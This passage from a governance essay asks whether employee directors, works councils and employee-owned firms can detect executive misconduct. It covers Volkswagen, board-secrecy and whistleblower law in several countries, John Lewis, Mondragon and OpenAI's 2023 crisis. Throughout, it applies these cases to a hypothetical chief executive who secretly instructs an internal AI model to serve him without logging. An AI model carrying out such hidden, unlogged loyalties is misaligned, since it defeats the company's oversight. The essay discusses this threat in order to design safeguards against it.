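Winterkorn resigned within days of the revelation. Osterloh wrote to employees that Volkswagen needed a culture where people could argue with their superiors and did not hide problems. Employee members joined a special committee of the supervisory board, which oversaw an investigation by an American law firm. Volkswagen never published a full report of the firm's findings. In 2016 the supervisory board recommended that shareholders formally approve the managing board's conduct during 2015, although the investigation was still going on. The supervisory board waited until 2021 to demand damages from Winterkorn, saying he had failed to clear up the matter promptly after a meeting in July 2015.

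Employee representatives were quicker to protect staff from the consequences of the fraud, which cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. In November 2016 they negotiated an agreement that cut up to 30,000 jobs without compulsory layoffs. This was a reasonable priority, since the assembly workers who had elected them had not designed the software and stood to lose their jobs because of it.

### Where employee representatives do use their power

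Employee representatives did restrain management in a dispute over jobs. In 2024 the chief executive, Oliver Blume, wanted to close plants in Germany and cut pay by 20%, according to Autocar's *Volkswagen to cut 35,000 jobs by 2030*. After months of talks and warning strikes, the two sides reached a settlement in December. It provided for cutting more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 and reducing the capacity of the German plants by 734,000 cars a year, as RTTNews reports. In return, most of the German operations got a job guarantee until 2030. Volkswagen would save €1.5 billion a year in labour costs, but the plants in Zwickau and Emden stayed open.

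That peace lasted about 18 months. On 26 June 2026 a German magazine revealed that Blume wanted up to 100,000 job cuts and the closure of four plants after 2030. Walsroder Zeitung's *Volkswagen* (2026) describes works council members and union officials as furious. In July the supervisory board rejected the plan because Lower Saxony and the unions opposed it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The car crisis*. Management then considered taking the plan to an extraordinary shareholders' meeting, Atlas News' *V007-ALEMANIA RECORTES VOLKSWAGEN* (2026) reported. Approval there normally requires three quarters of the votes cast. The families and Qatar's state fund together hold about 70% of all votes, so they might have reached that threshold if few small shareholders had voted. It is unclear whether such a vote could have overridden the two-thirds rule.

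On 3 September the board unanimously approved a revised plan. Volkswagen will cut 50,000 jobs on top of about 50,000 cuts already under way. Four plants, in Emden, Zwickau, Hanover and Neckarsulm, will stop making cars between 2031 and 2034 unless the company finds a competitive use for them. *Volkswagen board approves cutting 50,000 more jobs* (McHugh, 2026) reports that Daniela Cavallo, who chairs the works council, strongly criticised the plan over the summer but accepted the final version as necessary. Labour leaders said the compromise had prevented a "dangerous escalation" (The Irish Times, *Volkswagen approves plan to cut 50,000 jobs in broad overhaul*, 2026). ntv's *VW-Arbeitnehmer geben viel preis* (2026) judged that the employees had given up a lot and Blume had won. Staff power at Volkswagen thus delays and softens plans more than it prevents them, even on jobs, the subject employees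 care about most.

The works council can also help to remove a chief executive. Herbert Diess, who led the company from 2018, fought repeatedly with the council over job cuts, and it was among the groups that wanted him gone when the supervisory board replaced him in 2022. The families had also lost patience with him, partly over delays in the company's software.

All these disputes were about plans that management could not carry out without disclosing them. Workers notice when a plant is due to close. A secret instruction to an AI model would be much more like the diesel software, a small technical change that few people understood.

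### Did codetermination breed collusion?

Elson, Ferrere and Goossen (2015) argue in *The Bug At Volkswagen* that codetermination and the make-up of the supervisory board allowed the culture behind the diesel fraud. They give more detail in a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016). A board is supposed to watch the managers, who watch the employees. In their account, employees on the board help supervise their own supervisors, and so have little reason to want strict checks. Shareholder members respond by settling important matters informally with management. As a result, the full board meets less often, gets its papers late, and knows too little to monitor management.

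Elson and colleagues add that Piëch, the staff and the state of Lower Saxony all benefited from Volkswagen's growth, even when it brought little profit. Piëch wanted to build the world's biggest carmaker, while the staff and the state wanted jobs. The chief executive needed their support to keep his job, and could earn it by expanding. Good oversight needs some distrust between a board and its managers, and at Volkswagen nobody had much reason for distrust.

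This argument's point about shared goals is convincing. It fits Osterloh's support for Winterkorn in April 2015, and it does not depend on anyone taking a bribe. It also applies to AI companies, where many employees hold shares and believe in the company's mission. They might keep trusting a chief executive who delivers growth long after they should have stopped.

The claim that codetermination was to blame is weaker. Elson and colleagues themselves describe three problems at Volkswagen at once: a controlling family, a government shareholder and employee directors. Piëch dominated the company for two decades, first as chief executive and then as chair of the board, and his family's votes protected his position. A founder with super-voting shares could put growth above almost everything else in the same way at a company with no employee directors. The theory also predicts that employees will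 resist checks on employees, but Volkswagen needed checks on executives and senior engineers, whom assembly workers had no obvious reason to protect.

Managers below board level also concealed the fraud. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig sentenced the former head of diesel engine development to four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. Defence lawyers announced appeals, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil gegen Ex-VW-Manager* (2025). If these managers hid the software from the supervisory board, a board of shareholders' representatives alone might not have found it either. It is still unsettled how far up the company people knew. Winterkorn denies the charges, and the court suspended his trial because he was ill, according to dpa-AFX's *Landgericht stoppt Verfahren gegen Winterkorn vorläufig* (2025).

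The concealment only partly excuses the employee directors. Employees on a board are supposed to hear from colleagues what executives leave out of their reports. Engineers at Volkswagen knew about the software for years, but there is no public evidence that any of them told an employee director. If none did, this channel failed when it was most needed, possibly because most employee directors came from the works council and the union, which were strong in the factories and not among engine developers.

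Companies without employee directors have cheated in similar ways, so codetermination is not necessary for this kind of fraud. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines, most of them American, settled charges that they had sold more than a million engines with devices that defeated emissions tests. One of them, Cummins, agreed in 2023 to pay a record penalty of $1.675 billion over similar devices in pickup trucks, without admitting wrongdoing. Hino, a Japanese truck maker that belonged to Toyota, pleaded guilty in 2025 to a fraud that lasted about a decade.

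### How much one company can prove

Volkswagen is an unusual company, and people study its board because of its scandals. Frauds that employee directors may have prevented at other companies don't get the same attention. This case therefore doesn't show that codetermination causes misconduct, or even that it usually fails to prevent it.

Still, one case is enough to show that voting power does not always make staff representatives reliable monitors. At Volkswagen, they had enough votes, with Lower Saxony's help, to remove a chief executive, yet American researchers and regulators, not they, exposed the diesel fraud. The representatives most likely missed it because they lacked information about the software and had little reason to look for it, since neither their voters nor their allies on the board were asking. Adding more employee seats to an AI company's board would not fix either problem.

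The evidence about pay is firmer because it rests on a confession and court findings. It shows that an executive can compromise a powerful staff representative for about ten years at a cost that is small for a large company. Volkert led the works councils, sat on the supervisory board and helped to set his own official salary, so Hartz only had to win over one person. A staff body that rotates its leaders, or gives several members independent access to records, would cost more to buy off and be more likely to include someone who objects.

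## What an employee director may tell staff, unions and authorities

If an engineer at Volkswagen had told an employee director about the diesel software, the director could not simply have told the works council or a newspaper. Staff elect employee directors to speak for them, but these directors, like the rest of the board, owe their loyalty to the company and have to keep its secrets. They are of little use to the staff if they interpret this duty very strictly, but they can lose their seats, and perhaps their jobs, if they ignore it.

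### Secrecy on a German supervisory board

Section 93 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires members of the managing board to keep quiet about the company's secrets and other confidential information. Section 116 extends this duty to the supervisory board and specifically mentions confidential reports and discussions. *Verschwiegenheit* (Leuchters and Gieseke, 2023), a guide for new board members from the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, explains that the duty covers only secrets and confidential information that members learn in connection with their seat, not everything the board discusses. The duty continues after they leave the board.

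A member who deliberately reveals a company secret without authority commits a crime under section 404. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or two if the company is listed. Prosecutors can act only if the company asks them to, and the managing board makes that request when the suspect sits on the supervisory board. So if a director reveals a chief executive's misconduct, that chief executive could help decide whether the director faces prosecution.

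This threat has mattered less in practice than it might seem. Köstler (2010), in *Verschwiegenheitspflicht*, an earlier guide from the same foundation, knew of no such prosecution and no case in which a court had awarded a company damages for a leak. Removal is a more realistic danger. The supervisory board can decide by simple majority to ask a court to remove a member for a serious reason, so the shareholder members can get the request through even if all the staff members object.

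### Who decides what is secret

Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1975, in a case about the chemical company Bayer, that whether information is secret depends on an objective test. In Köstler's summary, a secret is a fact that only a limited group knows and whose disclosure would harm the company. Neither the chief executive, the chair nor a majority of the board can make something secret by declaring it so. Each member has to judge personally whether a fact is secret, and a court can review that judgment afterwards.

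The court said members may not disregard a "confidential" stamp without careful thought and, if necessary, expert advice. They could get that advice from outside the board if they chose an adviser who would not misuse the information. The court treated other members' votes and personal remarks as confidential in almost all cases, since people would otherwise not speak freely. But it accepted that the company's own interest may require discussing a boardroom matter with a closed group or even in public, for instance to clear up a misunderstanding.

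The Bayer judgment gives employee directors more freedom than many executives would like, but a director who misjudges what is confidential can lose their board seat and perhaps their job. In 2006 a Stuttgart court removed an employee representative from the board for passing board information to fellow members of the works council, saying that members may not decide for themselves what is confidential. Köstler agrees that personal opinion can't settle the question, but thinks the court went too far when it added that passing on information can be harmful even if it is no longer secret. The company also tried to dismiss the representative from their job. In 2008 the Federal Labour Court leaned towards the view that such a breach could justify dismissal, but found it disproportionate in this case because someone who had already lost the seat could not repeat the breach.

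Works council members have a looser duty of secrecy. They must protect only trade and business secrets that the employer has expressly declared confidential, and they may share even these with employee representatives on the supervisory board. No statute allows sharing in the other direction. A works council member who hears something odd about an internal model can tell the employee director, but the director generally can't tell the member what the board found out.

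Köstler objected to this strict separation, pointing out that the works council has its own secrecy duty and is a much smaller audience than the whole workforce. Leuchters and Gieseke, writing 13 years later, tell board members that they may not discuss confidential matters with the works council. But they say that members should consider the staff's interest in knowing something when judging whether it is confidential.

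### Grøngaard and Bang

The European Court of Justice's *Grongaard & Bang* (2005) concerned Knud Grøngaard, a staff-elected director of RealDanmark, a listed Danish financial company with almost 7,000 employees. On 23 August 2000, after an extraordinary board meeting, he told Allan Bang, the head of the financial workers' union, that RealDanmark planned merger talks with Danske Bank. Bang told his two deputies and a colleague in the union's office, who bought RealDanmark shares for about €48,000 on 31 August.

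In late September Grøngaard and Bang discussed the timetable and the expected rise in the share price. Bang passed some of this on, and the colleague bought another €214,000 of shares. When the companies announced the merger on 2 October, the price rose by about 65%. The colleague made about €180,000 and later received a six-month prison sentence. Prosecutors charged Grøngaard and Bang with unlawfully disclosing inside information, meaning unpublished information that would probably move a share price significantly.

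EU law allowed people to disclose such information only in the "normal course" of their employment, profession or duties. The Danish court asked whether this covered an employee director who shares it with the head of a union. The European court answered that this depends largely on how national law defines an employee director's role. But even where national law permits the disclosure, it must be closely linked to the director's duties and strictly necessary for carrying them out.

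The court reasoned from the purpose of the ban, which is to let investors trade on an equal footing. Each extra person who knows a secret makes it more likely that somebody will exploit it, so exceptions have to be narrow, especially for information as sensitive as a merger plan. Each disclosure in a chain has to pass the test separately, so Bang needed his own justification for telling his colleagues.

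Two Danish courts fined Grøngaard 5,000 kroner, but the country's Supreme Court cleared him in 2009. *The duty of secrecy of employee representatives* (2010), a briefing by the Danish law firm Gorrissen Federspiel, explains why. The merger affected 20,000 of the union's 50,000 members and threatened up to 3,500 jobs, and Grøngaard had wanted to discuss what position to take on it, which the court thought an employee director should generally be able to do. The firm concludes that employee directors may consult their union when a matter is very important to the staff and the conversation helps them represent the staff's interests.

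That reasoning would help an employee director much less in an insider power grab. A secret loyalty in a model might not lead to any job losses at the company, and most of the people in danger would be outsiders whom a union does not represent. The director would have a better argument if the same instructions also let executives spy on employees. The colleague's share purchases also show that executives have reason to worry about telling unions, even if the union's leader is honest.

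The EU has since replaced this law twice, in 2003 and 2014, but kept the exception for normal duties. Insider-dealing rules apply to companies with traded securities, so they would not cover a developer whose shares do not trade on any market. The secrecy duties in company law would still apply.

### Delaware and Britain

Delaware has no special secrecy rule for employee directors. A director who leaks board information may breach the duty of loyalty, and would usually be sued rather than imprisoned. Delaware courts generally let a director who represents a large investor share information with that investor. Employees who elected a director through their own class of shares might claim the same treatment, but nobody seems to have tested this, and sharing a secret with thousands of employees is quite different from sharing it with a fund's few managers.

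A Delaware director may inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the role, and a company that refuses has to prove that the purpose is improper. *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) involved a director with links to a hotel company's largest shareholder, which was in conflict with the rest of the board. The state's business court named three situations in which a board may withhold its lawyers' advice from a director: if the director agreed to this in advance, if the board openly formed a committee without the director, or if the director has become so clearly an adversary that they can no longer expect the company's lawyers to be advising them too.

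An employee director who accuses the chief executive of misconduct could soon be treated as an adversary. The board might then get legal advice on the accusation and withhold that advice from the director. To do so, it would need evidence of a real conflict, not just dislike of the director. This exception doesn't let the board withhold ordinary business records, such as the logs of an internal model.

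British directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while considering its employees' interests. They must use independent judgment, so a union can't instruct them how to vote. They can normally inspect the company's records, but courts may refuse to enforce this right when a director is about to lose their seat. In *Conway v Petronius Clothing* (1978), the High Court refused to order immediate inspection for directors whose removal the shareholders were about to consider.

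A German supervisory board is less able to keep information from a member, since every member may read the managing board's reports to it. But committees do much of the board's work, and the chair can bar members who don't sit on a committee from its meetings.

### Reports to the authorities

In the 1980s, two employee members of a German supervisory board contacted the national competition authority about their company's activities without telling the rest of the board. A Frankfurt court dealing with the case cited the need for "trusting cooperation" on the board. Köstler warns against this vague phrase, which could make almost any outside report look disloyal.

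Directors in this position have more legal protection today. A 2019 EU directive protects whistleblowers and expressly covers company board members, including non-executives. Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act, in force since 2023, allows people to reveal business secrets to an official reporting office if they have good reason to think this is necessary to expose a breach. They may go to the authorities without first raising the matter inside the company. If the company then punishes them, it must prove that it had another reason.

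The German act covers all crimes, some lesser offences and breaches of a long list of other rules. Breaches of the EU's AI Act were due to join the list in August 2026. The German act doesn't cover conduct that is alarming but breaks none of these rules. It also excludes information that affects national security, which could matter a lot at a company whose models are used for classified work.

Legal protection is patchier in the United States. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, and people who report suspected violations of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These laws mostly forbid retaliation by an employer, so they protect an employee director's job better than the board seat and may do little for an outside director. A 2016 law gives anyone who confidentially reports a suspected violation of the law to an official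 or a lawyer immunity under trade secret law. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models protects people who report catastrophic risks, but its strongest provisions cover only employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks.

British whistleblowing law protects "workers". An employee director qualifies through their ordinary job, but it is unclear whether outside directors do. Workers who report to their employer qualify for protection fairly easily. If they report to a regulator, they are protected only if the matter falls within that regulator's remit, and Britain has no regulator responsible for AI models in general.

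### A chief executive's undisclosed instructions

Suppose an engineer is also an employee director on the company's board. A colleague tells the director that the chief executive has ordered undisclosed instructions for an internal model to carry out the chief executive's requests without recording them. The director has seen one screenshot and does not know what the requests were.

| Whom the director could tell | Germany | Delaware | Britain |
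|---|---|---|---|
| Other board members | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The director's own lawyer | Allowed | Normally allowed | Allowed |
| Works council or union | Usually forbidden if the matter is confidential | Risky and untested | Risky |
| A public authority | Protected if the report concerns a crime or another listed breach | Protected mainly for securities violations | Protected if the matter is within the authority's remit |
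| All staff or the press | Protected only in an emergency or after the authorities fail to act | Little protection | Protected under strict conditions |

In Germany the director would first have to decide whether the instructions are a company secret. The chief executive's wish to hide them doesn't make them one, but publishing them could drive away customers, so a court might well find that the company had an interest in keeping them from the public. It would be hard to argue that the company had an interest in hiding them from its own supervisory board.

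An employee director's safest first step is probably to consult an independent lawyer without using the company's computers. In 2006, Hewlett-Packard's investigators used deception to obtain directors' private phone records while looking for the source of boardroom leaks. An AI company's chief executive might not need phone records to find a leaker if a model can already search everyone's work messages.

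The director could then approach the other staff members of the supervisory board and a shareholder member they trust, since board members have no duty of secrecy towards one another. Supervisory board members can normally talk freely to the managing board too, so one of them might warn the chief executive. Leuchters and Gieseke note that supervisory board members may have to keep a matter from the managing board when they are discussing possible misconduct by one of its members. The director should ask the others at the start to keep the matter from the managing board.

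Demanding a written report from the managing board would alert the chief executive, who could delete the instructions before answering. The director would do better to first ask the supervisory board to send an outside expert to secure the logs, which requires a majority. If the chair won't call a meeting, the director can call one, and it must take place within two weeks of the invitation. Dismissing the chief executive could take another month.

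The director could also report to the authorities before any of this, which makes sense if the chair is close to the chief executive. However, the director would have difficulty naming the offence. A chief executive who uses the company's model for private ends may be committing a criminal breach of trust, the offence at the centre of the Volkswagen payments case, but prosecutors would have to show that the company suffered a financial loss. With only one screenshot, the director might not be able to tell whether there was a crime.

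If the report fails, the shareholder members could ask a court to remove the director, and the chief executive could push for prosecution. The director would also lose the documents. Hengeler Mueller's *Supervisory Board Members Obliged to Return Documentation* (2008) reports a ruling by the Federal Court of Justice that members must return company papers when their term ends, even though the company can still sue them for years afterwards. Köstler disagrees with the ruling and thinks members should be able to keep their papers for as long as they can be held liable.

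In Delaware the chief executive often sits on the same board, so the employee director would do best to start with the outside directors. They can form a committee that excludes the chief executive and hires its own lawyers. A written warning would give them a reason to act, because directors who knowingly ignore signs of serious wrongdoing can be personally liable. If they do nothing, the employee director can ask the court for access to the company's records, which would probably take weeks at best. A report to the SEC would make sense if the company had told investors that it logged all use of its models. Meanwhile, the chief executive could fire the employee director from the engineering job, since most American employees have no general protection against dismissal. The employee director would then have to sue for retaliation.

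A British director would follow a similar order, beginning with the outside directors. Shareholders can normally remove a director by a simple majority after 28 days' notice to the company, so a founder with most of the votes could end the director's access to board papers in about a month. British courts do not enforce secrecy to protect serious wrongdoing if the information goes to somebody with a proper interest in receiving it. The police would have such an interest if the instructions were part of a crime, but a newspaper might not.

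### Proposed remedies

The two Böckler guides recommend that someone from the staff side of the supervisory board also belong to the works council's economic committee, which questions management about the business. This remedy needs no new law. Leuchters and Gieseke advise this person to ask the committee's questions in an open form that does not give away what the board knows, and to schedule the committee's meeting soon after the board's. In the example, the director could ask who can change an internal model's instructions and who reads its logs. The works council would then hear management's answer without the director revealing anything. An evasive answer might make others curious, though the question could also warn the chief executive.

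German law exempts supervisory board members who owe their seats to a public authority from part of the secrecy rule. They may report to that authority, including on company secrets relevant to the report, and the officials who receive the report must keep those secrets. At Volkswagen, the exemption covers Lower Saxony's representatives but not the employee directors. Parliament could create a similar exemption for employee directors, letting them inform a few named works council members, who would have to keep the information secret and could not trade the company's shares.

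A defined right to report to a regulator would be more useful against a power grab, because the regulator could investigate even if most of the board supported the chief executive. To help the director in the example, the right would have to cover undisclosed changes to whom a model obeys, whether or not they break any other law, so that the director would not have to identify a crime from a screenshot. The right should also protect the director from removal while the regulator investigates. This would work only if the regulator had the skills and legal power to examine the model.

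British banking rules go further and require bank directors to tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. A duty has an advantage over a right because a company can hardly accuse a director of disloyalty for doing what the law requires. But a duty could also lead directors to file many trivial reports to protect themselves, so it would need to be limited to a fairly narrow list of subjects.

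An AI company could adopt part of this voluntarily. A German managing board may lift the secrecy of company information, so it could declare in advance that any director may discuss the instructions given to internal models with a named authority. This would be weaker than a law, because the executives who made the declaration could withdraw it.

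## Employee-owned firms whose staff can remove the top executive

Executives are less likely to withdraw such a promise if their staff can dismiss them. Employee directors in Germany normally need help from a shareholder representative to dismiss an executive. At the John Lewis Partnership, a British retailer, and in the Mondragon cooperatives of Spain's Basque Country, bodies elected by the staff can do so alone.

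### How John Lewis shares power

The John Lewis Partnership runs department stores and the Waitrose supermarkets. Its founder, John Spedan Lewis, handed the business to a trust in two stages, in 1929 and 1950. A trust company now holds all the shares on behalf of the staff, whom the business calls partners. Partners cannot sell these shares, but they get a yearly bonus when profits are high enough.

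Every three years the partners, who have one vote each, elect a Partnership Council. The Council chooses three of the trust company's five directors and three members of the main board, which had nine members in 2024 (John Lewis Partnership, *Annual Report and Accounts 2024*). The chair of the business leads the trust company and the main board and is also the senior executive, so a dismissed chair would lose all three positions.

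Rule 10 of the Partnership's constitution gives the Council the power to dismiss the chair. A Korean summary of the rules, *John Lewis Partnership 2탄!! 헌법(Constitution) (상)* (2016), says the Council can do this if it judges that the chair has failed in the duties of the post or is no longer suitable to carry them out. Only elected councillors may vote. The grounds for dismissal are broad and do not require proof of a crime, which would help staff who strongly suspected a chief executive of misusing an AI model but had seen only part of the evidence.

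Accounts differ on the majority the Council needs to remove the chair, because the constitution leaves the procedure to the trust company's articles. The 1965 edition of the constitution required three quarters of the Council, and the resolution had to stand for a month before it took effect. A London School of Economics blog article mentions only "a majority vote". The Council can still dismiss the chair in extreme cases, according to Retail Gazette's *John Lewis Partnership to trim staff committee amid turnaround efforts* (2025), which also reports that the Council was due to shrink from 57 members to 43 in autumn 2025. If all 43 members have a vote, removing the chair would take 22 votes under a simple majority and 33 under the 1965 rule.

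Changing the constitution takes two thirds of the Council's voting members and the chair's agreement. The chair therefore can't delete Rule 10 alone, but can stop the Council from giving itself new powers, such as a right to inspect particular records.

### What the Council can find out

The chair must appear before the Council twice a year to account for the progress of the business. Councillors may put any question to the chair or the board, who must answer unless they believe answering would harm the Partnership. A chair could easily use that exception to hide something.

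John Lewis also has two employees called Independent Directors, who are not members of the board. Their "right to roam" lets them investigate any part of the business. Staff at an AI company would need similar access to find out who was giving instructions to an internal model. But the chair appoints the Independent Directors and they report to the chair, so this arrangement would work badly if the chair were under suspicion. An AI company that copied it would do better to let an elected council appoint the investigators and receive their reports.

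Partners can also write to the Gazette, a weekly in-house magazine published since 1918. It sets its own editorial agenda and prints partners' letters on any subject, including criticism of management, according to John Lewis Partnership's *How we share power*. An AI company employee who had noticed one odd instruction to a model could use such a magazine to find out whether colleagues had seen others, and the chief executive would read it too.

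### The votes on Sharon White

Sharon White, a former civil servant, became chair of the John Lewis Partnership in February 2020. The partnership reported a loss of £234 million for its 2022–23 financial year and paid no bonus. White was also exploring selling a minority stake to outside investors to raise £1 billion to £2 billion. The trustees could have blocked the sale or called a Council meeting that might have led to White's dismissal, according to Retail Gazette's *John Lewis Partnership trustees could block dilution plans* (2023). In a March 2023 staff survey, 85% of respondents were not confident that the company could deliver its strategy, Personnel Today reported.

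According to The Grocer, 55 of the Council's 61 members took part in two ballots on 10 May 2023. They declined to support the past year's performance in the first, but backed White to lead the business forward in the second. Neither result was binding, and removing White would have required a separate resolution under the constitution. White promised the same day that John Lewis would always be employee-owned (Saker-Clark, 2023, *‘John Lewis will always be employee-owned’ boss pledges as staff give backing*).

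In October 2023 White asked the board to start looking for a successor, and she left in September 2024 as the shortest-serving chair in the company's history. The criticism may have influenced the decision, but the annual report presents it as ordinary planning towards the end of a five-year term. The Council can remove a chair but does not choose the successor. Until January 2024 that choice belonged to the outgoing chair. The trust company then changed its articles to give it to the board, which appointed Jason Tarry from the supermarket chain Tesco.

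The Council has apparently never dismissed a chair. It has come closer to showing real discontent than the 2023 result suggests. In a 2017 confidence vote, just under two thirds of its members backed White's predecessor, Charlie Mayfield. Support rose above 75% the next year, according to Retail Gazette's *John Lewis employee council holds secret vote* (2018). By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, an unused power to stop somebody remains a claim. Still, the confidence votes give the Council a milder step to take before dismissal, and councillors who are used to voting on the chair every six months would probably find an emergency vote less daunting.

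Everything the Council judged in 2023 was public, including the loss, the missing bonus and the planned sale. Its record shows that elected staff will criticise a chair over results, but gives little evidence of whether they would discover a secret abuse.

### Mondragon's two councils

Mondragon is a federation of mostly industrial cooperatives. Its roughly 264 firms, 98 of them cooperatives, employ almost 82,000 people in total (Basterretxea, Cornforth and Heras-Saizarbitoria, 2020, *Corporate governance as a key aspect in the failure of worker cooperatives*). Each cooperative governs itself and may leave the group.

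Each member of a cooperative contributes capital and has one vote, however much capital they hold. Members meet in a general assembly, which elects a governing council from among them. The governing council acts as the board of directors. It appoints the chief executive and can remove them. Members also elect a social council to represent them as workers. It advises on matters such as pay and safety and passes information between management and workers, but usually can't block decisions.

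Mondragon's members have more formal power than the staff of John Lewis, because their representatives fill the whole board and choose the chief executive. This power does not always protect individuals who disagree with the majority. In 1974 some members of Ulgor, Mondragon's oldest cooperative, went on strike over a new system for grading jobs. The governing council expelled 17 of the leaders and the assembly upheld the decision, though it readmitted them some years later. An engineer who raised a warning at an employee-controlled AI company might likewise need protection from colleagues as well as executives, especially if the warning threatened everyone's income.

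Many people who work for Mondragon have no vote. Its industrial firms employed 38,772 people in 2018, and 14,455 of them worked in subsidiaries that were not cooperatives. AI companies rely heavily on contractors and staff abroad, who could also be left without a vote in an employee-controlled company.

### The failure of Fagor

Ulgor later became Fagor Electrodomésticos, which made household appliances and was for decades the largest industrial cooperative in the world. In 2005 its managers proposed buying Brandt, a French competitor with 4,700 employees, with a great deal of borrowed money. The governing council agreed, and 82% of the members who voted in the assembly approved the purchase. Fagor had 10,543 employees the next year. By 2013 its sales had fallen by a third in five years, and it asked the Mondragon group for €170 million. NCEO's *Mondragon's Fagor Cooperative Declares Bankruptcy*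 reports that the group, which had already provided €300 million, refused. Fagor went bankrupt, and its members lost the capital they had paid in.

Many academics blamed Fagor's bankruptcy on Spain's property crash, which hit sales of new appliances, and on cheap competition from Asia and Turkey. Basterretxea and colleagues accept that both mattered but think governance contributed. An internal analysis by Mondragon also found failures of governance and management. The bankruptcy administrator pointed to the debt from Brandt and to Fagor's slowness in moving production to cheaper countries. The delay was partly a choice by Fagor's governing bodies, whose members stood to lose work if production moved.

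Research inside Fagor in the 1980s and 1990s described members who received plenty of accounts, business plans and production figures but could not make sense of them. Many of these members also believed that management was withholding the important facts. Social council members who tried to summarise the papers often needed help interpreting them. The governing council had no independent outside members who might have explained the figures or argued with the managers.

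Conventional companies make bad acquisitions too, so Fagor's failure is weak evidence against staff control in general. It's better evidence that a vote gives little protection when voters depend on the executives to understand the question. An AI company could publish every instruction given to its internal models and still leave its staff in the same position as Fagor's members, unable to tell which of thousands of pages mattered. A staff body would need its own experts, and probably its own AI tools, to search that many records. John Lewis at least gives its Council a budget, which its constitution sets at 1% or more of the previous year's pay and bonuses.

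### Owning shares without controlling the company

Most employees who own part of their company have much less power than the members of a cooperative. In the United States, the usual form is an employee stock ownership plan, a type of retirement plan in which a trust holds company shares for the staff. A trustee votes the shares, and the company's board usually appoints the trustee. In a company without publicly traded shares, staff have a legal right to instruct the trustee only on a few large matters, such as a merger or the sale of the whole business. They have no such right when directors are elected, so the board can choose the person whose votes keep it in office.

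The Tribune Company, an American newspaper group, became fully employee-owned in this way in 2007. The investor Sam Zell arranged the deal, which loaded the company with debt, and he became chair and chief executive. The employees had no vote on the deal. Tribune filed for bankruptcy a year later.

In 1994 unions at United Airlines negotiated a deal in which pilots, machinists and managers accepted pay cuts in return for 55% of the shares and three of the 12 board seats. In October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, the chief executive, James Goodwin, warned employees in a letter that the airline would "perish" within a year if it did not stop losing money. The pilots' and machinists' unions demanded that he go, and he resigned before the end of the month. United was bankrupt by December 2002. Employee owners can therefore force out a chief executive quickly, but in this case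 they did so partly because he had given them accurate bad news.

At AI companies, options and promised shares carry no vote until the company delivers the shares, and even then founders or a special trust may hold most of the votes. OpenAI's employees had no votes in 2023. They held units that entitled them to part of the profits of a company controlled by a non-profit board.

### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

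Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI unit and offered jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to join him. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal but was among the 97% of staff who signed a letter threatening to leave.

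Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed with two new members. In March 2024 a law firm the company had hired concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not made removal necessary. Altman then rejoined the board.

The staff made up their minds in about three days, without most of the evidence. Sutskever later testified that he had sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Without such details, employees had only a vague accusation to weigh against the fact that most of them liked Altman and the company seemed about to collapse. Their decision was understandable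 on those facts, and perhaps right. But an executive who was misusing the company's models could also benefit from staff deciding so quickly and knowing so little.

The threat worked because the company was worth little without its staff, which is also why researchers have a strong bargaining position in 2026. The staff's profit units helped less directly. The planned share sale valued OpenAI at almost three times its price earlier in the year, so nearly everybody stood to lose a lot of money at once and for the same reason. That made it much easier for hundreds of people to act together over a weekend, and it also gave them a strong reason to want the old leadership back, whatever it had done.

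### Equity as a conflict of interest

This conflict would probably be stronger in an insider power grab. Suppose an engineer has $5 million in company shares and finds evidence that a model has a secret loyalty to the chief executive. If publishing the evidence would cut the share price by 30%, the engineer would lose $1.5 million, as would every colleague with a similar holding whose support the engineer needs. A John Lewis employee on £25,000 has far less to protect. According to John Lewis Partnership (2026), the bonus for the year to January 2026 was 2% of pay, which would be £500 for this employee.

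Shares can also give staff a reason to speak up. If outsiders discovered a secret loyalty in a few years' time, it might destroy the company, so an employee who plans to hold shares for a decade should want to find and fix it now. An employee who plans to sell next month would be better off if it came out after the sale. Staff at an AI company are therefore least reliable as a check just before a share sale or stock market listing, when many of them are waiting to sell.

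John Lewis avoids much of this problem because its staff can't sell. In the 1990s a member of its council called for a debate on selling the business, which could have brought each worker about £70,000, The Independent reported. Management refused to put the question to a staff vote. Critics could fairly call that undemocratic, but it kept one generation of employees from selling a business meant for their successors too. The protection may end in 2043, 21 years after the death of Elizabeth II, because the trust is tied to the lives of Edward VII's descendants.

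### Hansmann's argument

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), Yale law professor Henry Hansmann argues that investors own most large companies because they can make decisions together more easily than workers can, even though workers are on site and know more about how managers behave. Investors mostly want the same thing, a higher return. Workers differ in their jobs, skills, age and pay, so they disagree about which plant to close or whom to promote, and these disputes take time and damage goodwill. Worker ownership is therefore common in law firms, where the partners do similar work and often share profits by a simple formula, and rare in companies with many kinds of staff.

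Voting can also produce bad decisions when interests differ. Suppose an AI company with 1,000 employees considers a deal that would bring its 100 top researchers $10 million each and cost the other 900 people $500,000 each. The staff as a whole would gain $550 million, but with one vote per person the deal loses by 900 to 100. If votes follow shares instead, and the researchers hold 60% of them, the deal passes. But the researchers could also pass a deal that brought them only $1 million each and cost their colleagues the same $450 million.

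United Airlines fits the theory fairly well. Pilots, machinists and managers had different contracts and different ideas about what they had been promised, and the flight attendants never joined the plan. Mondragon seems to manage a wider range of jobs partly by limiting pay differences, with top salaries traditionally around six times the lowest. But the economist Gabriel Burdín found in 2016 that in worker-managed firms in Uruguay, which also limit pay differences, the most able members were more likely than others to leave.

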